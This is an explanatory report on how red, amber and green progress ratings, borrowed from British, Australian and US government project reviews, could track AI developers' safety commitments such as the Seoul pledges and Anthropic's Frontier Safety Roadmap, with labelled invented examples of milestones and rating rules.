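# Traffic-light ratings for tracking progress on AI safety commitments

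## What traffic-light ratings are and which AI safety commitments they could track

A traffic-light rating, or RAG rating, marks a piece of work red, amber or green to show how it stands against its plan. Governments and companies use these ratings to track building works, weapons programmes and software projects, largely because a manager with a long list of projects can quickly find the ones in trouble.

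Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and publish plans for handling severe risks. These promises are usually called commitments, even when they are not legally binding. Outsiders tend to learn whether a company kept a commitment only after the fact, if at all. A traffic-light rating could show them earlier whether the work is on course. Nobody appears to publish such ratings for AI safety commitments yet, so the evidence on how they work in practice comes mostly from government and software projects.

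### The three colours

The plainest definitions are in the *Guide to Preparing an Assurance Review Report* from the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which oversees the British government's largest projects. A project's timing is green if the project is on or ahead of schedule, amber if it is behind but has realistic plans to recover, and red if it is behind and likely to finish late.

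NISTA's reviewers give each project an overall colour to show how confident they are that it will be delivered on time, within budget and to the required quality. Green means success looks highly likely. Amber means success looks feasible but significant problems already need attention, and red means success currently looks unachievable. Some organisations add blue for finished work.

In this invented example, one commitment passes through all three colours. In May 2024, a company promises to publish a document by 10 February 2025 on how it will manage severe risks from its AI models. It plans to finish a draft by 1 September, complete an outside review by 31 October and get the board's approval in January.

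| Date | State of the work | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 | The draft is ready on the planned day. | Green |
| 15 November 2024 | The outside review has not begun, but a reviewer has agreed to finish it by mid-December, which still leaves time for the board. | Amber |
| 20 January 2025 | The review has found large gaps, and the board cannot meet to approve a new draft until March. | Red |

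In this example, the colour changes because the chance of keeping the promise on time falls, while the promise and the deadline stay the same. The rating is already red on 20 January, three weeks before the deadline, even though the company has not yet broken its promise. The rating ignores the quality of the document unless the plan sets a standard for it, so a company that publishes a few thin pages on 10 February could stay green throughout.

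### Capability thresholds and company grades

AI companies and their critics often use "red line" to mean a capability threshold, a level of ability in an AI model that calls for stronger safeguards. This has little to do with a red rating. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic lists the protections it plans to have for each threshold.

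A threshold is about the model, whereas a progress rating is about the work on safeguards, so the rating doesn't show how dangerous the model is. A company can be rated red because a safeguard is months late, even though its models are still far below the threshold that would require it and there is no immediate danger. Another company may be rated green because every promised safeguard is already running when its model crosses a threshold, even though that model is more dangerous than any before it. Anyone who uses colours for both should label them clearly, or readers will take a red rating for late work as a sign that the model is dangerous.

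Overall safety grades are easier to mistake for progress ratings, because they do judge companies' conduct. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence on 37 indicators that ranged from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. They graded against absolute standards of performance, not against what each company had promised to do by June 2026. A company that promises very little and does it on time could therefore be green on every commitment and still fail the Index. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, but that grade doesn't show whether any particular promise of Anthropic's is running late. The Index also marks whether a company's grade has risen or fallen since the previous edition, but it doesn't compare the company's progress with its plan, as a progress rating does.

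### Four kinds of commitment

The oldest of the main sets dates from 2023, when the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies. Apple joined in July 2024. One commitment is to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run the model. The companies took on the commitments immediately and intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues, so the commitments have no completion date. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two further difficulties. The wording often leaves unclear what a company must do to meet a commitment, and nobody set up a mechanism to monitor compliance. The paper suggests that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing the actions taken on each point, which would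 at least give a rater a first date to work with.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments include a promise with a deadline. They appeared on 21 May 2024 with the AI summit in Seoul, and their official page is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first and four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The signatories undertook to assess the risks of their models and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Most of these commitments have no end date either, but the companies also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February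 2025. The invented company above was trying to keep this promise, which suits a traffic-light rating well because anyone can check whether a company published a framework by the deadline.

A safety framework is a company's own document on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Each framework contains many commitments, some of which suit a colour rating better than others. Anthropic's promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months is easy to track because it recurs on a schedule. Its promise to maintain its present protections against weapons misuse can be rated on any given day as kept or broken. Other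 protections are due only when a model crosses a threshold, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen. Rating such a promise beforehand would require estimating that date, and the rating would be only as reliable as the estimate. More generally, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) found it difficult to determine whether companies had kept the commitments in their frameworks.

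Company goals with target dates are the AI safety commitments most like the projects that managers devised traffic-light ratings to track. The leading example is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic maintains under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The goals mainly cover security, safeguards, alignment (making sure that models do not themselves cause harm) and policy. The version of 19 October 2026 has five goals with target dates. One is to publish, by 15 December 2026, a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. The public version leaves out some details that Anthropic considers sensitive, but full-time staff and the board see the full version.

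Anthropic says the goals on this list are "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will "openly grade" its progress. Its promise to keep a Roadmap and report whether it meets the goals is firmer than the goals themselves. A red mark on a Roadmap goal would therefore mean that Anthropic was likely to miss a target it had set itself, which is less serious than breaking a promise. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic itself thinks falling short would reflect poorly on it. That harm to its reputation would be a kind of sanction, provided outsiders can see the shortfall.

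### How companies and outsiders report progress today

Anthropic reports on its Roadmap through a log of dated notes, and it posted twelve between 2 April and 19 October 2026. In some it announces that it has met a goal, and in others that it has moved a target date, reworded a goal or retired one. It gives reasons, often at length, and keeps earlier versions of the goals available, so a patient reader can reconstruct what it promised and when. But Anthropic writes a note only when it has met, changed or retired a goal, and as Williams and Freund observe, it both sets the goals and judges its own progress on them.

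Outsiders have used several other formats. Wang and colleagues divided the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave each company a percentage. For the Seoul deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed which companies had published a framework and which had not. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, gave letter grades.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) comes closest to a progress rating, giving each signatory a short status. It lists OpenAI's framework as published, with implementation in progress, and Anthropic's as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answers. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it lists the extent of implementation as "not clear". These statuses describe how far the work has got, but a rating would also have to compare that with how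 far it should have got by then. "In progress" could be green for a company in the second month of a two-year plan and red for one whose deadline has passed.

Two web searches found no red, amber and green ratings of AI safety commitments from a developer, an institute or a government. This was a small search, and it could not have found ratings that companies keep private. Developers may well use such ratings internally, as large organisations commonly do.

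### What a rating before the deadline adds

The signatories in Seoul had almost nine months to produce a framework. In November 2024, with about three months left, the UK AI Safety Institute led a conference in Berkeley on progress against the commitments, which included presentations on the major suppliers' frameworks (McDermid, 2024). Public grades came only after the deadline, when the Midas Project gave no company better than a B-, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Traffic-light ratings published in November would have shown the British and South Korean governments, which had received the commitments, which companies to press while there was still time to meet the deadline.

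A verdict has the advantage of resting on something that has already happened, while a rating given before the deadline is partly a forecast. NISTA's guide defines red as success that appears unachievable, yet NISTA (2026) says in its annual report on major projects that a red rating does not mean a project will fail. These statements are consistent because reviewers rate a project as they find it, before anyone has acted on their recommendations, and assume that the current risks stay as they are. Red therefore means that the project will probably miss its objectives if nobody changes anything.

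In the year to March 2026, 18 British projects moved from amber to green and one from red to green. Of the 189 projects in the portfolio at the end of that year, 109 were amber, 34 were red, 29 were green and 17 were exempt from rating. Because the ratings are conditional forecasts, their accuracy is hard to judge afterwards. When a red project delivers on time, the reviewers may have been too pessimistic, or their warning may have prompted someone to fix the problems, and the colours alone don't show which.

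Still, an uncertain forecast can be more useful than none. Two of Anthropic's Roadmap goals have a target date of 1 January 2027: a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, and a central record of all the company's critical AI development activities, which AI would check for threats. None of the twelve notes in the log concerns either goal. Anthropic writes that it hopes and expects to meet its targets on time or early, but it says this about the whole list. When the last notes appeared, about ten weeks before the target date, someone reading the log could not tell whether either project was nearly finished or badly behind.

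## Turning a commitment into milestones that can be checked

Most AI safety commitments come without a plan, so someone has to write one before progress can be rated. The plan defines its scope and lists milestones, which are checkable results due by stated dates. Every later rating uses this plan as its baseline.

### What a milestone has to specify

A milestone starts with a result, meaning something that will exist or be true when the work is done, such as "nobody can copy the model weights without the approval of two people." On any given day that statement is either true or false, whereas "improving security" is an activity that a company can honestly claim to be doing for years.

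The test is how people will check whether the company has achieved the result. It should specify what evidence counts, how good the evidence must be and who will judge it. Companies do best to choose the test before the work begins, because a team that has spent a year on a project will be tempted to choose one that the project passes.

Dates are the easiest part of a milestone to add. In September 2026, leading AI developers made safety promises to the Trump administration. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the developers and a White House task force have since agreed on deadlines for four of them. The developers are to launch internal safety teams and find outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, then set up internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. A rater can now tell when a company is late.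 But unless the task force also defines what counts as a safety team, a company could meet that requirement by giving three existing employees a new job title.

Each milestone also needs an owner who is accountable for it and has the authority to get it done. Published milestones can identify the owner by job title alone. Owners matter most when the work crosses departments, because each department may otherwise wait for the others. Anthropic expects this problem with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, since many of the goals require people in different departments and reporting lines to work together.

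Finally, the plan should list intermediate results, or nobody can rate the work before the deadline. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals that the company has completed or changed, includes a study of what its main systems would look like under extreme security. The first phase was an inventory of the components Anthropic would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic gave this phase its own date, which it later moved, and allowed two weeks afterwards to decide what to do next. The inventory is a useful intermediate result because the rest of the study depends on it. Money spent and meetings held are poor substitutes because both can increase without the work progressing.

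A company can meet a milestone on time and still change very little. Anthropic planned to finish an internal report by 1 April 2026 on how long to keep customers' data, which it uses to detect misuse. Within six weeks of the report, it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one. It completed the report on 29 March and announced on 5 May that it would not set a goal, although it was working on the problem in other ways. A rater would have had to mark both steps green. Yet outsiders cannot read the report, and neither step required Anthropic to change what data it keeps.

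### A test fixed in advance

Anthropic's goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" shows how a good test can make a vaguely titled goal checkable. Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Here the targets were classifiers, which are automated filters that block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for finding ways past its filters, and hundreds of people had taken part.

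On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method at least as good at finding weaknesses as all the bounty participants combined. The test would be a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. This is easier to check than whether red-teaming is world-class, which has no exact threshold, because anyone with access to both sets of findings can compare them. The team also could not easily lower the standard, because it depended on what outsiders found.

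Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026, about twelve weeks early, and announced it on 19 October. It had built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. The comparison covered eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers, or 24 pairs in all. According to Anthropic, the system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

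Anthropic judged this result itself, and the February test left it a lot of room for interpretation. "More substantial in aggregate" could refer to the number of weaknesses, their variety or their severity. Anthropic reasonably compared the system with the best human submission in each pair, but that comparison would miss the many different weaknesses a crowd may find, each of which needs fixing. The original goal covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons, while the published comparison mentions only biological weapons. The test was also slightly stricter than the goal, because it required the internal findings to be better, while a tie would have satisfied the goal.

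The mismatch made no difference with 23 wins out of 24, and most sensible ways of counting would probably have led to the same verdict on biological weapons, provided the scoring was fair. Outsiders cannot check whether it was, because the October announcement gives the score without the submissions or the scoring rules. Anthropic said it planned to publish a fuller account. A stronger test would have set the number of questions and the scoring rules in February and named an outside judge.

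The public goal also had no owner and no intermediate results. An outside rater in June 2026, halfway through, would have had nothing to compare with the plan. Anthropic could have aimed, for example, to match the bounty participants on two of the eight questions by the end of June and on five by the end of August.

### Goals that are harder to rate

The Roadmap's main security goal, "Leveling up across the board", is for Anthropic to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Leaving sensitive details out of the public Roadmap makes sense, because they could help attackers, but without them outsiders can't count how many of the improvements Anthropic has achieved.

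Suppose the list has 20 improvements and Anthropic completes 14 of them. That is 70%, which many people would call a strong majority. If Anthropic then adds five improvements and has finished none of them, the share falls to 56%. In October 2026 it did add goals in two areas, the physical security of data centres and platform security, because it expected both to matter more as it built more of its own data centres. The additions probably improve the plan, but outsiders cannot tell how much harder the target has become unless they know how long the list was before and after.

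A simple count also gives every improvement equal weight, but Anthropic writes that security depends on the weakest link, so it needs to get many small things right. If Anthropic finished 19 of 20 improvements and the unfinished one was meant to protect the easiest route to the model weights, it would far exceed a strong majority and still be badly exposed.

Anthropic could make this goal much easier to rate without publishing the list of improvements. It could state how many there are, what share it would count as a strong majority, and how many are so important that missing any one would mean missing the goal. An outside auditor with access to the list could then confirm the numbers.

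The problem with the extreme-security study was different, because nobody had set a test for it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal. It had made the inventory and built prototypes to measure how much extreme security would slow down its staff, but had not focused on physical security, which was part of the original description. On a strict reading, the physical controls were not yet due, because the deadline applied only to the first phase. A reader who took the description as a whole would see a shortfall, and a written test would have settled which reading was right.

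Some goals are easy to check but almost impossible to fail. For example, by 15 January 2027, Anthropic will either publish proposals on how policymakers could target the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. A one-page explanation would be enough, so the goal requires little more than that Anthropic say something by the deadline.

### What stated confidence adds

Anthropic has published how confident it is of achieving several of its goals. It was "highly confident" that it would finish the report on data retention and choose its first long-term security projects, both due on 1 April 2026, and it reported both done by 2 April. It had only "moderate confidence" in the red-teaming goal, explaining that it had a technical approach in mind that should work, but that progress on this research problem might be hard to predict.

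A company's stated confidence in meeting a milestone helps readers interpret a delay. If a company is late with an internal report that it was highly confident of finishing on time, something has probably gone wrong with its management or priorities. A delay in difficult research is less surprising, especially if the company warned of it at the start. Stating confidence may also make companies more willing to set ambitious goals, since they can admit in advance that they might fail.

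But "moderate" could mean a 50% chance or an 80% chance, and Anthropic does not say which. If it gave numbers, readers could eventually check them. For example, if its estimates were accurate, it would achieve about seven in ten of the goals it gave a 70% chance. That check would take a long time with only a handful of goals a year, but it is hardly possible with words alone.

The statements also leave out the date. Anthropic had moderate confidence that it could achieve the red-teaming goal, but it didn't say how confident it was of doing so by 1 January 2027. It also didn't publish a new estimate between February and October, although its team must have learned a lot about its chances in that time. A British project's delivery confidence, by contrast, can change from one review to the next. A rater can therefore use confidence stated at the start to understand the plan, but not as evidence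 of progress.

When a goal has several parts, it can be unclear which stated level of confidence applies to each. For its work on checking models' alignment, Anthropic had moderate confidence in the parts that used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and high confidence in the rest. It later reported that all its recent system cards, the documents that describe its models, included evidence from interpretability, but that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. The original statement did not make clear which level applied to those tests, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic had been overconfident.

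### Vague wording in twelve safety frameworks

Other developers' promises are often harder to check than Anthropic's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, at SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0%, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100%, then combined the scores into weighted averages. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

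Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could promise much more without inventing anything new. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The median governance score was 20%, while the best practices combined would have scored 75%. The median company scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk, so in many frameworks a rater would find no obvious owner for a milestone.

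These scores reflect omissions as well as vagueness, and the researchers deliberately used a standard more demanding than current practice in AI. They gave lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will", and they found such tentative wording throughout the frameworks. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even about major steps such as pausing development. Companies often promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. This vagueness helps explain why Stelling and colleagues found it hard to tell whether companies had kept their commitments. It also makes companies' future decisions hard to predict.

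Suppose a company writes, "We may consider pausing development if risks become severe." It could continue development through almost any emergency without breaking this commitment, because it never promised to pause and never defined "severe". A rater could not honestly mark the commitment green or red.

The framework that Stelling and colleagues used as their standard deals with this by pairing a threshold for a measurable sign of danger with a threshold for the strength of the safeguards. If a model reaches the first, the safeguards must meet the second. For example, a company could promise that if a model scores above 60% on a specific test of dangerous biological knowledge, it will not release the model until its filters block 99% of an agreed set of harmful requests. A promise tied to a threshold has no calendar date, but this one includes a result and a test, and the company can set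 dated milestones for building the filters beforehand.

Companies have reasons to avoid such precision. They don't yet know which safeguards will work, and a detailed promise made too early could tie them to a poor one. Precise promises may also make them easier to fine. California's AI safety law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law could therefore encourage companies to promise less, although it is meant to make them keep their promises.

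The study assesses what companies wrote, which may not match what they do. It put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, partly because Meta made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so their results do not cover the Roadmap or the rest of its 2026 policy.

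### Rewriting one of the Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles are even further from a plan that anyone could rate. King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, published ten principles on 4 December. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon worked on them, according to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). Ditchley intended the principles as values and limits to help companies and governments judge their choices, not as a system of regulation.

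It is unclear who has promised to follow the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to companies as signatories but says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that there is no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. A company would have to adopt a principle as its own commitment before anyone could rate the company's progress on it.

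One of the ten is about human accountability, and news reports describe it differently. Constantin writes that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. Faisal reports a stricter rule, that decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human. The milestones depend on which rule applies. A health insurer could let software refuse treatment automatically under the first rule, as long as a manager answered for the refusals, but the second would require a person to make each decision to refuse.

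*AI leaders get behind AI principles* (Gibson, 2026) quotes John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, as saying that engineers must be clear about who is accountable at each stage, test and monitor their systems, and be able to intervene when things go wrong.

The milestones below are an invented example and do not come from Ditchley or any developer. They use the stricter rule as Faisal reports it. In the example, a company sells an AI system that health insurers use to handle treatment requests, and it adopts the principle in January 2027.

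| Due date | Result | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | The company has published a list of its products that customers use in decisions about care, with the job title of the person accountable for each. | An outside auditor compares the list with customer contracts and finds nothing missing. | Chief legal officer |
| 30 June 2027 | The system cannot refuse treatment unless a member of the insurer's staff decides to do so. | An outside tester submits 1,000 made-up requests, and no refusal goes out without a recorded human decision. | Head of product |
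| 31 December 2027 | Insurers' staff usually overrule the system when it wrongly recommends a refusal. | The tester inserts 200 wrong recommendations. Staff overrule at least 180, and the company publishes the result. | Head of safety |

The company needs the first two results to reach the third, because it cannot add a human decision to a product it has overlooked, and staff cannot overrule a system that sends out refusals automatically. A rater could therefore tell by the summer whether the company was on track for December.

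The third milestone matters most, because busy staff may approve whatever the system recommends. The company could then pass the second test perfectly while the software made every decision in practice. The third is also the hardest to meet, since the staff work for the insurers. The head of safety would need contracts that allow the tests and oblige insurers to give their staff enough time for each case. The pass mark of 180 is a judgement too. Before fixing it, the company should find out how often staff make mistakes without the system, or it might set a mark that no insurer could reach.

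A company that met all three milestones would still have covered only part of the principle. The milestones concern care, and a company whose systems help courts or armies would need very different tests. They also leave out uses of AI that nobody has thought of yet, for which broad principles may be more useful than a list of dates.

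## How evidence becomes green, amber or red

Once a commitment has dated milestones, someone has to decide which colour the evidence supports. Reviewers of the British government's largest projects choose a colour by judging how likely the project is to succeed. In the Australian state of Victoria, project teams estimate how late or over budget they will be and look up the colour in a table of thresholds. Both methods need some changes before they suit AI companies' commitments.

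### Judging the chance of success

The table condenses the British definitions of delivery confidence from an annex to the IPA's 2024-25 annual report on major projects. The IPA became part of NISTA in April 2025.

| Colour | Success on time, on budget and to the required quality | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Appears highly likely | No major outstanding issue appears to threaten delivery significantly. |
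| Amber | Appears feasible | Significant issues already need managers' attention. They appear resolvable, and prompt action should prevent a delay or overspend. |
| Red | Appears unachievable | Major issues with the project's definition, schedule, budget, quality or benefits do not appear manageable. The project may need a new scope, or may not be viable at all. |

NISTA's 2025-26 report describes amber in the same terms, and Highways Magazine (2026) quotes the same definition of red in its coverage of the report.

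Until June 2021 the British scale had two more ratings. Amber/green meant that success was probable but needed constant attention, and amber/red meant that success was in doubt. A project whose success is in doubt now has no obvious colour, because it falls between feasible and unachievable. Amber has therefore become very broad, and most rated projects are amber, so readers learn little about a project from an amber rating alone.

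Australia still rates its government's digital projects on five levels of confidence, from high to low. The top two, as described in the Digital Transformation Agency's *What are Delivery Confidence Assessment (DCA) ratings and how are they used?*, closely match the British green and the old amber/green. Three colours are easier to read at a glance, and a sentence of explanation beside each can restore most of the lost detail.

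British reviewers consider much more than the schedule when they choose a colour. NISTA's guide defines green, amber and red for each element they should consider, including the project's scope, governance, staff and dependence on outsiders. Skills, for example, are amber if shortages may affect the schedule or quality, and red if shortages already affect them very significantly. Reviewers may score these elements informally, but the overall rating "is not a calculation", according to the guide. They extrapolate from the project's past progress, current state and plans.

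They also rate the project as it is being run, even if its aims are achievable in principle. This matters for AI safety because companies often promise things that others have already done. Suppose a company promises a filter much like one that a competitor already uses, but gives the job to two engineers who are busy with a product launch. The rating should be poor, even though the filter is feasible.

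A good reviewer can also notice when the parts of a project don't fit together. In March, a company might finish a system for detecting theft of its model weights, and in October it might hire the people who will respond to the alerts, both on schedule. Both milestones would be green, but nobody would act on an alert during the seven months between them.

The drawback is that sensible people can disagree about whether a project's success is "highly likely" (green) or only "feasible" (amber). Highways Magazine reports that the £10 billion Lower Thames Crossing road project slipped to amber in NISTA's analysis. Yet the official responsible for it had rated it green at the end of March 2026. The official recognised that risks remained but thought the project had dealt with them well enough, mainly because the government had provided another £1.66 billion. NISTA publishes its own rating in place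 of the official's if it has recently reviewed or supported a project, which may explain the difference.

Judged ratings can work for promises as well as projects. The Scottish Government's *Ministerial Accountability Board* (2026) uses similar definitions for recommendations and commitments that involve the prison service and a regional health board. The people responsible for each action rate their own confidence in completing it. For an AI company's public commitment, a rater could leave out cost, which outsiders seldom know, and judge only whether the company will do what it promised, on time and to the promised standard.

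### Measuring against thresholds

Victoria's project teams rate themselves against the criteria in *Major Projects Performance Reporting 2025* (2025), from the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO). The table shows the criteria for 2025-26.

| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Likely to be 0-3 months behind the approved schedule | Likely to be 4-6 months behind | Likely to be more than 6 months behind |
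| Cost | Likely to be 0-10% over the approved budget | Likely to be 11-20% over | Likely to be more than 20% over |
| Scope | Clear, and achievable within budget and schedule | Risks are emerging, but the project is managing them | At risk, and the government must act and make a decision |
| Benefits | Good measurement systems, with reliable and current data | Immature systems and unreliable data | No measurement systems and no data |

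Thresholds make ratings easier to check. People who agree that a project will finish eight months late must also agree that its schedule is red, whereas under the British definitions they could still disagree about whether success was feasible. The thresholds still require judgement, because the words "likely to be" mean that someone has to forecast the delay, and a team that wants a green rating can produce an optimistic forecast.

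The boundaries can also leave gaps. A project that expects to be three and a half months late falls between green and amber, unless the team rounds the figure. It is safer to define green as "up to three months" and amber as "more than three and up to six months".

AI companies would also need much tighter limits on delays. British infrastructure and construction projects last 14.8 years on average, according to NISTA, so a six-month delay adds about 3%. Anthropic gave itself just over ten months for its red-teaming goal. Under Victoria's thresholds, that goal could have been three months late, nearly 30% over its allotted time, and still been rated green.

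Thresholds based on a percentage of the planned time would solve that problem, but sometimes the consequences of a delay matter more than its length. If a company plans to release a model on 1 June but the filter that makes it safe won't be ready until 15 June, the two-week delay is serious unless the company also postpones the release.

### Twenty security controls in forty weeks

In this invented example, an AI developer promises to put 20 security controls in place within 40 weeks. It plans to finish one every two weeks, so it should have 10 by week 20, but by then it has only 7.

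The company has therefore completed 70% of the controls it planned to complete by now. It has averaged 0.35 controls a week, and at that pace it would take 20 ÷ 0.35 = 57 weeks to complete all 20 and finish 17 weeks late. To finish on time, it must complete the other 13 controls in the remaining 20 weeks, or 0.65 a week, which is 1.86 times its pace so far.

The colour depends on which of these figures the rater uses. The thresholds below are illustrative.

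| Rule | Green | Amber | Red | Rating at week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plan completed | 90% or more | 60% to under 90% | Under 60% | 70%, so amber |
| Forecast delay | Up to 2 weeks | More than 2 and up to 8 weeks | More than 8 weeks | 17 weeks, so red |

The share of plan doesn't account for the time left to recover. If the company continues at the same pace, it will have 14 controls at week 40. That is still 70% of the plan, so the first rule would give amber on the day the company missed its deadline with six controls unfinished. The forecast is a better guide for a promise with a deadline because it estimates whether the company will be on time, which is what readers care about.

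But forecasts are unreliable at the start. If the company had finished only one control by week 4, the predicted finish, calculated the same way, would be week 80. If it then finished another in week 5, the prediction would move up to week 50. A rater might reasonably wait until several controls are due before relying on the forecast.

The required pace helps test whether a recovery plan is realistic. Late work with a realistic plan can still be amber under NISTA's guide, so the company could argue for amber if it can explain how it will almost double its pace. The explanation has to be more than a promise that everyone will work harder. For example, the company might have spent three months building an access system that most of the remaining controls depend on. If that system now works, the company has a good reason to expect faster progress.

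Estimating how long each unfinished control will take would give a better forecast. In DTA's *Delivery management*, teams on projects in the highest confidence band judge progress by such estimates, while teams on those in the lowest judge it by time spent. Measured by time spent, the company would be half finished at week 20 even if it had completed nothing.

Suppose the company estimates that the other 13 controls will take 24 weeks. It would then finish in week 44, four weeks late, and the rating would be amber under the forecast rule. But the estimate implies a much faster pace than the company has managed so far, so the rater should ask what has changed. If the company did the easiest controls first, even 57 weeks may be optimistic.

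### When a long record hides recent trouble

An average pace can hide a recent change. The two companies below both have 7 controls at week 20, but one is speeding up and the other has almost stopped.

| | Controls finished in weeks 1-10 | Controls finished in weeks 11-20 | Finish at the average pace | Finish at the pace of the last 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 | 6 | Week 57 | Week 42 |
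| Company B | 6 | 1 | Week 57 | Week 150 |

Ten weeks is too short for either figure in the last column to be precise. Still, under the forecast rule, recent progress would make Company A green and Company B red, which is much more useful than calling them equally late.

*IT Dashboard* (2011), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), examined a public website that rated about 800 federal IT investments. The site compared each investment's cost and progress with its plan. A difference of up to 10% was green, 10% to 30% was yellow, and anything larger was red. But GAO found that the site calculated the difference over the investment's whole life, so years of good performance could outweigh months of bad performance.

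GAO examined eight investments between October 2010 and March 2011 and found that two were rated green for cost or schedule when their recent performance deserved yellow. One was a Department of the Interior financial management system with a record going back to 2003. By July 2011, its ongoing work would have had to slip by at least nine years to turn the schedule rating yellow, and by more than 30 years to turn it red.

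The White House budget office, which ran the site, said at first that this was not a problem because agencies updated their data every month. GAO replied that the ratings still mixed new data with old. By September 2011 the budget office was preparing calculations that gave more weight to current work, and it had told agencies to report that work in pieces of six months or less.

The same thing could happen with a recurring AI safety commitment. Suppose a company promises to test its safeguards every month, does so for four years and then misses three months in a row. Its overall completion rate looks excellent at 94% (48 of 51 tests), but it has completed only half of the tests due in the past six months.

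GAO considers the latest six months a reliable basis for judging current performance. That may be too long for AI safety goals that last less than a year, but with a very short period, one late milestone could turn a healthy project red. A rater could base the colour on the recent record and publish it alongside the full record, which would show how far the company had drifted from its original plan.

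### Combining several milestones into one colour

Readers usually want one colour for a whole commitment, even when it has many milestones. The strictest method is to use the colour of the worst milestone. APM Assurance SIG's *Assurance assessment toolkit* (2012), a white paper from a group of British project specialists, applies this rule to ten aspects of a project, each scored from 0 to 10, so a single red makes the whole project red. A project with nine perfect scores and one 2 would score 92 out of 100 and be red, while a project with a 6 for every aspect would score 60 and be green.

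This rule makes a serious problem hard to miss, but it produces many red ratings when the list is long. If each of 20 milestones has a 10% chance of being red, independently of the others, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. The company would be red most of the time, often because of something minor, and readers would stop paying attention.

Averages have the opposite fault of hiding a bad rating behind good ones. The American website averaged three ratings for each investment: one for cost, one for schedule and one from the agency's chief information officer. On its ten-point scale, 7 or more was green. An investment with 10 for cost, 2 for schedule and 10 from the chief information officer would average 7.3, so it would be green overall even though its schedule was red. If the officer's rating was lower than both of the others, however, it became the overall rating. This let a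 well-informed officer override cost and schedule ratings that were too high, but it didn't help if the officer was too optimistic.

An average can also hide the failure of an essential safeguard. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House AI commitments, using information from before the end of 2024, Meta got at least 60% overall but 0% for protecting its model weights. The researchers found no adequate public evidence, but Meta may have had good protections that it didn't describe. It would have received the same zero if they had found proof that it had none. Only three of the 30 questions concerned the security of weights, so a company could fail all three and still score 90%.

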